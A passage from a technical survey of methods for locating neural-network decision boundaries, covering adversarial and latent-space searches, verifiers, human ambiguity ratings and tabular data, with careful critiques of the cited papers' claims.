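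It is hard to know how far these results apply to other networks. This network has only two classes, so no third class can block a search or lie nearer than the target. Its inputs are 200 coefficients, which Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say makes the search easier because a solver is more likely to find the global minimum in a smaller space. The distances cover only changes that those coefficients can describe, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to alter. The network also has a smooth activation function, while many others use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each of many small pieces of the input space, so the linear formula is exact until the path leaves the piece it started in. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary expect their comparison with attacks to hold for networks trained on pixels, but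 results from one network aren't enough to confirm that.

Nearest boundary points also help judge individual predictions. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* reports that misclassified inputs tend to be much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that the correct class for a misclassified input is usually the one across the nearest boundary. If an input's distance to the boundary is smaller than its measurement error, there is little reason to trust the prediction.

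*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* restricts the search to chosen features. In its example, a model recommends refusing bail to an unemployed man of 40 with two prior arrests. If only one feature changes, he would have to be 54 or have no prior arrests to get bail. If several features can change together, being 45 with one prior arrest is enough. Whether that is the smallest change depends on how many years of age are treated as equal to one arrest, which someone has to decide before the search begins.

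### BOSS: asking for equal probabilities

Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia (2021), in *BOSS*, train a small generator network to produce an image with chosen class probabilities. The user supplies a reference image x, the desired probabilities, and a tolerance for each. The generator g turns a fixed random vector v into an image, which goes into the classifier. Training changes only the generator, to minimise

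(mean squared difference between g(v) and x) + λ × (cross-entropy between the desired and actual probabilities).

Because v and x never change, the generator, unlike an adversarial autoencoder, doesn't learn to handle other images. Training it adjusts the pixels of one image indirectly, through the generator's parameters. After each round, the program raises λ if the probabilities are outside their tolerance and lowers it if they are inside. It stops when the image meets both tolerances or after a set number of rounds.

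To get a boundary point, the user asks for a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes. As with Baluja and Fischer's loss, going past the desired probabilities raises the loss, which prevents overshoot, but the similarity term still pulls the image towards the original. In the one-dimensional example used earlier for autoencoders, with the input at −2 and the boundary at 0, the output a satisfies

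2(a + 2) = λ(½ − σ(a)).

No finite λ makes *a* exactly 0. The probability gap is 0.48 at λ = 8 and 0.09 at λ = 80, and getting the gap below 0.0001 requires a λ of about 80,000.

In the boundary images that Alkhouri and colleagues print for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two classes' scores are far from equal. An image made from a photograph of an eagle gets 0.54 for "red wine" and 0.39 for "espresso". The other two images get 0.46 and 0.26, and 0.58 and 0.32. These gaps of 0.15 to 0.26 are more than a thousand times DeepDIG's tolerance. None of the three pairs includes the class of the original photograph, so BOSS can target boundaries that a search outward from the image might never reach, but the result is then not the nearest boundary point.

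Alkhouri and colleagues report averages only for their other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, BOSS reached a single chosen class every time, in about 17 seconds per image, and changed the images by 1.16 units on average. The Carlini–Wagner attack, set to stop at the boundary, changed them by only 0.42 units but took 97 seconds. The classifier assigned BOSS's images to the target class with much higher confidence, which partly explains the larger change.

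Alkhouri and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of hard problems. The proof starts from one of these, CLIQUE, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of points, with some pairs joined, contains k points that are all joined to one another. They build a classifier with one input per point, one hidden unit per point and one hidden unit per join. The unit for a join turns on only when the inputs for both its ends are close to 1. One output adds up the point units and the other adds up the join units. An input with k entries at 1 produces the required probabilities only if the k corresponding points have all k(k − 1)/2 joins between them, so a program that could always find such an input could also find cliques.

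The result means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It doesn't show that the problem is hard for the networks people train, because the classifiers in the proof are built only to encode cliques. It also doesn't rule out good approximations, since the proof requires the probabilities to match exactly.

The proof assumes that k is greater than 3, so that the desired probabilities are unequal. It excludes k = 3 because three points have three joins, which would make the desired probabilities 0.5 each, and an all-zero input already produces those.

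*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves a theorem closer to the nearest-point problem. For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within a given distance of x gets a different class. If one does, there is also a decision boundary within that distance. This is also a worst-case result, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proof without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice.

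### HopSkipJump: finding the direction from labels

All these methods need gradients, which an outsider querying an online service doesn't have. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, looks for a nearby boundary point using predicted classes alone. It starts from any image that the classifier puts in a wrong class. *PopSkipJump* describes each round as three steps:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified image and the original x to get a boundary point x_t.
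2. Classify random points close to x_t and use their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Move from x_t in that direction by ‖x_t − x‖/√t, where t is the number of the round.

The estimate in step 2 is essentially an average of the random offsets from x_t, with the sign reversed for those that land in the original class. Offsets along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving a vector that points into the wrong class's region.

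Step 3 moves away from both the boundary and x, but the next bisection returns to the boundary at a closer point. Suppose x is at the origin of a plane and the boundary is the vertical line at 1. If the first bisection ends at (1, 3), the distance from x is 3.16. Moving right by 3.16 gives (4.16, 3), and the line from there to the origin crosses the boundary at (1, 0.72), a distance of 1.23. Another round reduces the distance to 1.07, close to the minimum of 1.

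This assumes a perfect estimate of the direction. With a flat boundary, d input dimensions and B random points, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true perpendicular is about

1 / √(1 + πd/(2B)).

With 100 points, the cosine is 0.27 for MNIST and 0.02 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Reaching 0.27 for the photograph would take about 19,200 points. A low cosine slows progress but still helps, since a single random direction on MNIST typically has a cosine of about 0.04.

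Estimating the direction takes most of the queries. Chen and colleagues increase the number of random points in proportion to the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, ten rounds use about 2,250 and thirty use about 11,200. Bisection on MNIST adds only about 15 queries per round. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) applies HopSkipJump with perturbations restricted to a low-rank form, and shows its progress on photographs at stages from 100 to 20,000 queries. Low-rank perturbations take fewer numbers to describe, so the search has fewer directions to sample, but the nearest boundary point it can reach may be further away than the true nearest one.

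### How close the best methods come

Because each of these methods gives an upper bound, the smallest distance that any of them finds is the best estimate. *AttackBench* (2024) used this to rank 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and found that the best were nearly as effective as all 102 combined.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended the approach to combinations of attacks. They ran a pool of minimum-distance attacks on 30 adversarially trained image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. They chose a combination on 17 of the classifiers and tested it on the other 13. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, it scored between 98.4 and 99.95 per cent for Euclidean distance, where 100 per cent means matching the best result of the whole pool on every image.

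The procedure used 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for restarts from random positions and runs aimed at particular classes, and only 3,300 for ordinary single runs. Because the problem is nonconvex, a single run from the original image evidently misses closer boundary points often enough to justify the extra runs.

The score measures how far the average distance falls below the largest distance in the set, as a percentage of the same gap for the pool's best distances. A score of 99 per cent can therefore allow an average more than 1 per cent above the pool's best. If the pool's best distances average 1 and the largest distance is 5, it allows an average of 1.04, which is 4 per cent higher. The pool's best distances may also be larger than the true distances to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues report average distances in line with those from earlier attacks, but both sets of distances are upper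 bounds too.

Finding the exact distance requires a complete verifier, a program that either finds an input with a different class within a given radius or proves that none exists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains how to bisect on the radius, halving the range of possible distances with each answer from the verifier. Each answer can take a very long time because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

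Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), measuring distance by the largest change to any one pixel. They tested several radii in parallel, so one answer could make the remaining runs unnecessary. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

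Verifiers that use less compute give a lower bound on the distance instead. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) identifies interval bound propagation as the least computationally demanding. This method replaces each pixel with the range of values within a chosen radius and computes the range that each later value in the network could take. If the correct class's logit stays highest throughout these ranges, no boundary point lies within that radius. The true distance lies between this bound and the best attack's result, but the interval can be wide. Bosman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between the smallest successful change and the certified lower bound was significant in every case.

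Marro and Lombardi made the most direct comparison between attacks and exact distances. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they took the best result from a pool of seven attacks for each input, which overestimated the exact distance by an average of between 2.04 and 4.65 per cent. The errors were regular enough to predict the exact distance from the attack's result, with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A pool of attacks is therefore a good substitute for exact computation on networks of that size. Bosman and colleagues note that current verifiers do not scale to large networks, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

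## Searching the latent space of a generative model

A search for the nearest boundary point can change any pixel, and its objective does not require the result to look like a digit. Searching a latent space limits the results to images that a decoder can produce from a code. If the decoder has learnt its training data well, most of these look like images in the dataset.

### Averaging codes instead of pixels

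Suppose one image has a white vertical stroke in column 8 on a black background, and another has the same stroke in column 18. Their average has two grey strokes, one in each column. Averaging treats each pixel separately, so column 13, which is black in both images, stays black in every blend. The straight line between two images in pixel space therefore passes through double exposures. Now suppose a decoder generates the image from a code that specifies the stroke's column. The code halfway between 8 and 18 is 13, which decodes to a single white stroke in column 13.

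In practice, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its inputs never learns to decode the codes between theirs, so those codes may decode to nonsense. Two kinds of generative model address this during training. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to each code before decoding it, which forces neighbouring codes to give similar images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random codes into images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, whatever the random code.

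A straight line between two codes can pass through codes unlike those the generator was trained on. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a GAN for MNIST whose codes are 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The length of such a code is close to 10, but the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7.1, and fewer than one random code in 100,000 is that short. StyleGAN, which much of the work on boundary search uses, first passes the random code through an extra network. Researchers interpolate between that network's outputs instead, which tends to change the image more smoothly.

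### Bisection through a decoder

Write G for the decoder, and w_s and w_t for two codes. The path between the decoded images is

x(a) = G((1 − a) w_s + a w_t),

with a running from 0 to 1 as before. The path is a straight line in the latent space and usually a curve in the space of images. If G is continuous and the classifier assigns the two decoded ends to s and t, the logit difference again has to reach zero somewhere along the path. Bisection works as it did between two images, except that the program averages codes and decodes each midpoint before classifying it.

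The search should check the classifier's labels on the decoded endpoint images, since encoding and decoding a real 4 may produce an image that is classified as a 9. The generator must also produce the same image each time it decodes the same code. StyleGAN adds random noise to fine details, so the program has to keep that noise constant throughout the search.

Halving the segment of codes halves the upper bound on the distance between the images, though not necessarily the distance itself. If the two codes start 10 units apart and the decoded image moves by at most 5 units per unit of code, then after twenty halvings the images at the ends of the bracket are at most 0.00005 units apart.

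A path through a good latent space consists of plausible images rather than double exposures, but it can still pass through a third class. A digit that changes smoothly from a 4 into a 7 might well look like a 9 on the way.

The search can only find boundary points that the generator can produce. Nesmachnow and Toutouh's CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values but are generated from codes of 80 numbers, so the images that the generator can produce form a surface of at most 80 dimensions. Similarly, if a generator of handwritten digits can't produce a seven with a crossbar, the search will never find one on the boundary. The search will also miss the faint pixel noise that would move a photograph across the nearest part of the boundary, unless the generator can produce that noise. The nearest boundary point may therefore be much closer to the decoded source image than any that the search finds.

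### Mimicry

Mimicry, which Oliver Weißl and colleagues present in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, can move some features of an image towards the target faster than others, whereas bisection along one path moves them all at the same rate. It uses a class-conditional StyleGAN, which takes the desired class as input alongside the random code. StyleGAN's extra network outputs a code with several layers, each feeding a different stage of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

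The search goes as follows:

1. Generate an image of the source class from a random code. If the classifier predicts another class, draw a new code.
2. Take the class with the second-highest probability as the target, and generate a code for it.
3. Mix the two codes layer by layer. Each layer of the new code is κ times the source layer plus 1 − κ times the target layer, and κ can differ between layers.
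4. Decode the mixture, classify the image, and score how evenly the classifier divides its confidence between the two classes.
5. Use an evolutionary algorithm to propose new sets of weights, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, creates new ones by combining and randomly altering them, and retains those with the best scores. It needs only the classifier's probabilities, not gradients.

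The extra weights let the search reach many more boundary points. Suppose there are two layers, one for shape and one for colour, and the logit difference is 6 − 12a − 4b when the shape has moved a fraction a of the way to the target and the colour a fraction b. Moving both together reaches the boundary at a = b = 0.375. With separate weights, the search could also move the shape halfway and leave the colour unchanged, or take all of the target's colour and move the shape only a sixth of the way. The logit difference is zero for all three images, though they may look very different.

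Weißl and colleagues define the boundary between two classes as the point where each has a probability of one half. This is stricter than a tie for first place, because probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would not qualify. Targeting the class with the second-highest probability is a sensible shortcut, although that class doesn't always have the nearest boundary.

### How close Mimicry gets

Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a WideResNet network as the classifier. They compared it with two earlier methods that don't aim at a chosen class. DeepJanus describes a digit by the control points of its curves, moves those points, and looks for pairs of similar images that the classifier treats differently. It can't run on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because nobody has a comparable description of a photograph. SINVAD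 uses the latent space of a variational autoencoder and repeatedly adds a random amount to one number in the latent code.

The abstract of the journal version of *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, dated October 2025, claims that Mimicry's inputs are up to 25 times closer to the theoretical decision boundary. The current preprint does not make this claim. It presents the distances in box plots, with significance tests, and concludes that Mimicry's inputs are significantly closer than those of both competitors. That conclusion is too broad, because the difference from SINVAD on MNIST has a p-value of 0.283, above the preprint's threshold of 0.05.

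The factor of 25 would matter little in any case, and image quality is a better reason to prefer one generator to another. The theoretical boundary here is perfectly balanced confidence, so a closer input is one with more nearly equal class probabilities. Near a crossing, where the gap between the probabilities shrinks in proportion to the distance along the path, halving that distance five times reduces the gap 32-fold. Given a latent code on each side of the boundary, bisection could therefore make up the difference in five more classifications, provided no third class lay between them.

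Mimicry also takes between 17 and 53 times as long as SINVAD to run 15,000 iterations across the five datasets. It took about 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet. Its generator for ImageNet has 158 million parameters, compared with about 20 million for each of its other generators.

The search does worse when it starts far from the boundary. An earlier version of *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* tested a simpler form of Mimicry on 100 starting images per dataset that the classifier labelled correctly with a probability below 1, and on another 100 that it labelled correctly with a probability of exactly 1.0. The researchers allowed 100 iterations per image and counted how often the prediction changed to the intended target.

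| Dataset | Starting probability below 1 | Starting probability of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82 | 8 |
| FashionMNIST | 99 | 17 |
| SVHN | 100 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 93 |

The researchers attribute the drop to distance from the boundary and note that when a classifier is fully confident, its output can't guide the search. However, a reported probability of 1.0 is often rounded, so ranking the logits, where they are available, would still identify the second most likely class.

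### Moving the codes towards the average

A GAN produces its strangest images from unusual codes. A common remedy is truncation, which moves each code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and at ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Lower values of ψ give more typical but less varied images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) examines how changing ψ affects a boundary search.

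Truncation also shortens the path between the source and target codes. If both codes move towards the same average, their difference becomes ψ(w_s − w_t), so at ψ = 0.6 the path is 60 per cent of its original length. A shorter path doesn't guarantee an easier search, because a more typical source image may also lie deeper inside its own class.

Merabishvili and colleagues tried two searches. The first truncates the codes, mixes chosen layers of the source code with those of a rival class, and bisects on a single mixing weight. It accepts an image once the classifier no longer predicts the source class and the image is still very similar to the truncated source image. Any new class satisfies the first condition, so the image may have crossed a boundary other than the one with the rival. The second search lowers ψ in steps, without mixing, until the prediction changes, which moves the code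 towards the average. It stops at the first step across the boundary, so its result can lie well past it, but bisecting between the last two values of ψ would fix that.

They used StyleGAN2 generators for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and aimed for 25 images per setting. Two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its source class. The table shows how many images they accepted and, in brackets, how many random codes were tried. In the adaptive setting, the program lowers ψ separately for each code until that code gives a usable image.

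| Search | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 (504) | 23 (431) | 13 (275) |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 (455) | 24 (392) | 17 (158) |
| Mixing, adaptive ψ | 15 (161) | 22 (169) | 13 (255) |
| Lowering ψ only | 19 (499) | 25 (93) | 16 (266) |

On MNIST, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid images. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was four images out of 25, which could easily be due to chance, and FashionMNIST had little room for improvement. Truncation also reduced variety. The average perceptual difference between valid MNIST images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

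According to the abstract, mixing detects faults at a higher rate than truncation alone, but on FashionMNIST truncation alone has the higher rate, at 26.8 per cent compared with 13.0 per cent for the best mixing setting. Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault rate as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong, but the printed figures equal the number of valid images divided by the number of codes tried. For MNIST without truncation, 11 divided by 504 is 2.18 per cent, which is the rate in their table. The printed rates are therefore useful for judging how many codes the search uses up, but they are a poor measure of how often the classifier fails.

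### When the decoder jumps

The argument for bisection holds only if the decoder is continuous, and some good decoders aren't. A vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) has a learned codebook, a fixed list of code vectors. Before decoding, it replaces each vector in an image's code with the nearest one in the list. Suppose one part of the code is a single number and the codebook contains 0 and 1. As the number rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the decoder receives 0 until the number passes 0.5 and 1 after that, so the image changes abruptly.

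Along a line between two codes, each part can switch only a limited number of times. If an image has 49 parts and each switches once, the line contains at most 50 different images. Bisection will still find two neighbouring images with different predictions, but they may look noticeably different, and the classifier may not give tied probabilities for either. The same problem occurs when the classifier is a decision tree.

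*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) presents ARGUS, a method that uses a VQ-VAE. ARGUS moves the code of an original image a fixed fraction λ (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3) of the way toward the code of an image from another class. It then decodes the result and checks whether the classifier gets it wrong, but it doesn't look for the boundary. During training, two discriminators push the mixed codes and the decoded images to resemble real ones.

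For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Duan and colleagues took ten original images and mixed each with 30,000 others. On MNIST, LeNet-5 misclassified 20.9 per cent of the mixtures at λ = 0.1, 31.3 per cent at 0.2 and 43.8 per cent at 0.3. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 36.6, 49.2 and 62.8 per cent. The best competing method reached 19.6 per cent on LeNet-5 and 18.0 per cent on ResNet-50. Duan and colleagues also report that every original image yielded at least one error, which is less impressive given that there were ten originals and 30,000 attempts at each.

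The three rates come from different paths, because the training depends on λ and each weight should be used with the network trained for it. The rates therefore don't quite support the conclusion that about a fifth of the MNIST paths cross the boundary within their first tenth. The tables also start at λ = 0.1, so they don't show how many predictions change when the network only encodes and decodes an image.

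Removing the codebook would make the decoder continuous, but the images would be less faithful to the originals. When Duan and colleagues removed it on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.2, the average structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.82 to 0.66. The error rate also fell, from 40 to 32 per cent.

### Evolving the codes directly

All these searches mix two codes. Nesmachnow and Toutouh instead start from random codes and evolve them directly. They tell a conditional GAN which class k to draw and let an evolutionary algorithm alter the code. They compare two scores, both of which the algorithm tries to maximise. The first is 1 minus the highest class probability. The second is

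(1 − difference between the two highest probabilities) + (1 − probability of class k).

They call an image ambiguous if the classifier still predicts k but its top two probabilities differ by less than a threshold. They try thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.1, and even 0.1 is a thousand times DeepDIG's tolerance. They generated 1.5 million images for MNIST and about four million for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of these met the 0.1 threshold and how many the classifier assigned to a wrong class.

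| Dataset and score | Wrong class | Class k, gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first score | 359,572 | 56,796 |
| MNIST, second score | 523,273 | 33,265 |
| CIFAR-10, first score | 2,321,268 | 247,634 |
| CIFAR-10, second score | 2,990,348 | 38,153 |

The second score produced fewer near-ties of this kind, even though it includes the probability gap, because it is highest for a tie between two classes other than k. Such a tie scores 2, a tie between k and another class scores 1.5, a confident wrong prediction scores 1, and a confident correct one scores 0. The search therefore moves past the boundary of class k towards images for which the classifier gives two wrong classes nearly equal probabilities. A score for finding boundary points between k and a chosen class t should reward high, equal probabilities for those two classes.

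The first score has a different weakness. With ten classes, it is highest when every class has a probability of 0.1, so inputs with high scores may be nearly tied among many classes.

The counts also overstate how much of the boundary the search covered. Nesmachnow and Toutouh stored every image from 300 runs per score on each dataset. Many of the 56,796 images are probably near-copies, because an evolutionary algorithm makes new codes by altering old ones. The evolutionary search still found more wrong predictions than repeated local search with the same number of evaluations, 523,273 against 410,017 on MNIST with the second score.

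### Ambiguous to the classifier or to people

When a classifier gives equal probabilities to "5" and "6", the image may be a half-closed loop that people would argue about, or it may be a plain 5. The half-closed loop has no clearly correct label, so it would be unfair to count either answer as an error, but the plain 5 exposes a weakness in the classifier. Because the probabilities are the same in both cases, only people can tell which kind of image it is.

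Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people would classify all their images correctly, but they describe no test of this, and nobody can have looked at each of the millions of images. Duan and colleagues asked ten students to rate how realistic 140 altered images were compared with the originals. Images made with λ = 0.3 averaged above 3 on a four-point scale, while the competing methods mostly scored below 2. But these ratings measure resemblance, and a slightly altered 5 can closely resemble the original while looking a little like a 6. The two annotators in the truncation study addressed the question more directly by judging whether images were valid examples of their source class. The images they accepted were ones that the classifier got wrong and people would not.

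Weißl and colleagues collected the most informative ratings because they recorded which class people saw. For Mimicry, the table shows the percentage of ratings that named the source class, the target class, or any recognisable class. The last two columns show the percentage that named any class for the competing methods.

| Dataset | Source | Target | Any class | SINVAD, any class | DeepJanus, any class |
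|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0 | 42.2 | 96.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 41.7 | 28.0 | 94.4 | 75.7 | 81.6 |
| SVHN | 24.0 | 32.5 | 86.5 | 67.3 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 80.3 | 58.9 | – |
| ImageNet | 18.8 | 6.4 | 71.1 | 70.7 | – |

Mimicry produced the most recognisable images on every dataset, though its lead over SINVAD on ImageNet is negligible. The journal abstract's claim of up to 36 per cent higher validity matches the CIFAR-10 row, where validity rises from 58.9 to 80.3 per cent, a relative increase of 36 per cent but a difference of 21 percentage points.

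Recognisability is a weak test, because people may recognise something other than the source or target class. On ImageNet, they named one of those two classes in only 25 per cent of cases for Mimicry, and saw something else in another 46 per cent. SINVAD did slightly better, with 31 per cent for the two classes together. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs an existing photograph, which at 128 by 128 pixels leaves enough detail to identify it, while Mimicry mixes two kinds of object into something that may be unfamiliar.

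The CIFAR-10 row shows that an image can be ambiguous to a classifier without being as ambiguous to people. Mimicry searched for images that gave the classifier equal confidence in the source and target classes, but people named the source about five times as often as the target. DeepJanus shows the same pattern on MNIST, where people saw the original digit in 69 per cent of cases and the other digit in 9 per cent.

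On MNIST, Mimicry's ratings split almost evenly between the source and target classes, at 46 and 42 per cent. This is consistent with its digits being ambiguous to people too, but doesn't establish it. The averages would be the same if each image divided the raters or if nearly half the images were obvious examples of the source class and nearly half were obvious examples of the target.

AmbiGuess, which Michael Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to create images that are ambiguous to people, whereas GASTeN trains a GAN to produce images on which a given classifier has low confidence. A clear image of a 5 would satisfy GASTeN's aim if the classifier had low confidence on it. Noise might too, which fits Gomes's remark that such generators often produce noisy examples. An image that is ambiguous to people might still get a probability of 0.99 from the classifier. That would be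 a sign of overconfidence, and the image would be no use as a boundary point.

To find images that are ambiguous in both senses, one can search for a small probability gap and then show each image to several people, recording the answers separately for each image. Ten raters are enough for a rough test. If each rater is equally likely to see a 5 or a 6, at least three of the ten will choose each digit 89 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of people see a 5, three or more of the ten will choose another digit about 1 per cent of the time.

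## Many classes, tables and text

Researchers have tested most of these methods on images from ten classes or fewer. A classifier with 1,000 classes has far more boundaries to search. Bisection also relies on in-between inputs, which tables and text often lack.

### How the cost grows with the number of classes

DeepDIG uses four autoencoders per pair of classes, or 2c(c − 1) for c classes. That is 180 for ten classes, 19,800 for 100 and 1,998,000 for 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues needed about a minute for one MNIST autoencoder. At that rate, 1,998,000 would take 3.8 years, and larger images would take longer.

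Sharing autoencoders between pairs of classes would reduce the number needed. With one network per target class, as Baluja and Fischer used, a search from 4 to 9 could pass an image through the "9" network and then the "4" network, and a search from 9 to 4 could use them in reverse. A thousand classes would then need only 1,000 networks. But each network's task would be harder, because it would have to handle images from 999 other classes. Even with ten classes, most of Baluja and Fischer's images failed to reach every target.

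Berk and colleagues designed U-DeepDIG so that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. They report that it works as well as DeepDIG on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, based partly on the margin between the generated images and the class boundaries. All three datasets have ten classes, so these experiments don't test the method on the problems with hundreds of classes that motivated it.

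Bisection still has to run separately for each pair of classes, but it takes little compute by comparison. 1,000 classes form 499,500 unordered pairs. Finding 100 boundary points for each pair, with 17 halvings per point, takes about 850 million classifications, or about five days at 2,000 images a second.

### Pairs with no boundary near the data

Many of these pairs of classes are probably not worth searching. Liang and colleagues describe the decision boundary in embedding space as a union of flat pieces, each separating two classes that tie for the highest logit. Each class occupies a convex region, and two regions need not touch, because a third class may have a higher logit wherever the two tie.

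With a two-dimensional embedding, few pairs of classes can share a boundary. If 1,000 convex regions divide a plane, at most 2,994 of the 499,500 pairs share an edge. However, many image classifiers have more embedding dimensions than classes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, every set of logits comes from some embedding, so every pair of classes shares a boundary somewhere in that space. But there may be no image with that embedding, or only one unlike any real photograph. For example, an image with equal scores for "teapot" and "goldfish", and lower scores for the other 998 classes, might not look like either.

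*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* suggests focusing on classes that share features, such as the digits 5 and 6, instead of sampling unrelated pairs. A simple way to find such pairs is to classify the whole dataset and count how often each class comes second to another. If each of 1,000 classes had ten frequent runners-up, DeepDIG would need 20,000 autoencoders instead of nearly two million. But this selection omits boundaries that no ordinary image approaches but an attacker might still reach.

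A failed search is weak evidence that two classes share no boundary near the data, because a poor weight for DeepDIG's autoencoders can also make the search fail. The failure rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Table rows with no midpoint

Tables often contain categories, such as a person's occupation. Programs usually encode a category as a list with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for each of the others. If a nurse is (1, 0) and a teacher is (0, 1), their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). A neural network will classify that midpoint, even though the midpoint describes neither a nurse nor a teacher.

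Whole numbers cause the same difficulty. Balance-Scale, a small standard dataset, records the weight on each side of a scale and its distance from the centre, all as whole numbers from 1 to 5. The classes are "left", "right" and "balanced". Suppose the left side has a weight of 2 at distance 2 and the right side has a weight of 1 at distance 5. The scale tips to the right, because 2 × 2 is less than 1 × 5. Raising the left weight to 3 tips it to the left, because 3 × 2 is more than 5. A left weight of 2.5 would balance the scale, but weights must be whole numbers, so a classifier that has learnt the rule gives these two neighbouring rows different labels, with no possible row between them.

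The intermediate value theorem doesn't apply to such data, and with a finite number of possible rows, an exact tie would usually be a coincidence. The best result to expect is a pair of neighbouring inputs with different labels, like the 8-bit images that differ by at most one brightness step per pixel.

A simple way to find a pair is to start with two rows from different classes and turn one into the other by changing one feature at a time. The label must change somewhere along this chain. If the rows differ in eight features, the chain has nine rows, and bisection finds a change of label in three classifications. The eight changes can be made in 40,320 orders, and different orders may lead to different pairs. As with images, the row on the other side of the change may belong to a third class.

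Searching a table also requires deciding which rows count as neighbours. In a table of finished tic-tac-toe games, replacing one x with an o changes a single feature but produces a board that could never occur, because the players take turns. A search that allows this step would find label changes between a real game and an impossible one.

If a table also has a continuous feature, such as a blood test result, adjusting that feature may produce a tie. The classifier's output must vary continuously for this to work, which rules out random forests and other models built from decision trees. These models can instead produce ties over whole blocks of inputs. If 100 trees vote and split evenly between two classes, the tie remains until a feature crosses one of the trees' thresholds. The decision boundary then has volume, unlike that of a typical smooth network.

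### Widening the search until the label changes

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) combines bisection with random changes to both numbers and categories. It guides the search with SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between a model's output for one row and its average output. If the average output is 0.3 and one applicant's is 0.7, income might contribute 0.5 and age −0.1. The method uses only the sizes of these contributions, so it represents this applicant as (0.5, 0.1).

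The search has four stages:

1. Pick a feature at random, favouring those with large SHAP values. If it is a number, add random noise. If it is a category, switch to another one, favouring those with similar SHAP values.
2. Repeat with larger changes until the label changes. Keep the last row with the original label and the first row with a new one.
3. Bisect between these rows until their lists of SHAP sizes are within a set distance of each other. Return the row with the new label.
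4. Move the features back towards their original values one at a time, accepting each move only if the new label remains. Replace any invalid category with the nearest valid one in SHAP order.

For an attack on a chosen class, the search accepts only rows with that label and favours changes that bring the row closer to the class's average SHAP sizes.

The stopping rule in stage 3 can go wrong in two ways. A contribution of 0.5 and one of −0.5 have the same size, so the search may stop while the rows are still very different. A change of category can also make the SHAP values jump, so the distance may never become small enough, and the printed loop has no limit on the number of steps. Averaging in stage 3 also produces invalid categories at the midpoints, but Kazoom and colleagues specify how to replace them only in stage 4.

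They tested the attack on datasets of credit card approvals, forest cover types, Titanic survival, Balance-Scale and tic-tac-toe. Their eight models included logistic regression, several tree-based models, TabPFN (a transformer for tables) and the language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. On the last three datasets, the attack always reached the chosen class for all eight models. On credit approvals and forest cover, it succeeded between 95.37 and 97.61 per cent of the time for seven models, and every time for RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

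These rates don't show how close the search came to the boundary, because the results tables omit the distance between the original and changed rows. With no limit on distance, a success rate of 100 per cent would be trivial to reach by replacing each row with any row already in the target class.

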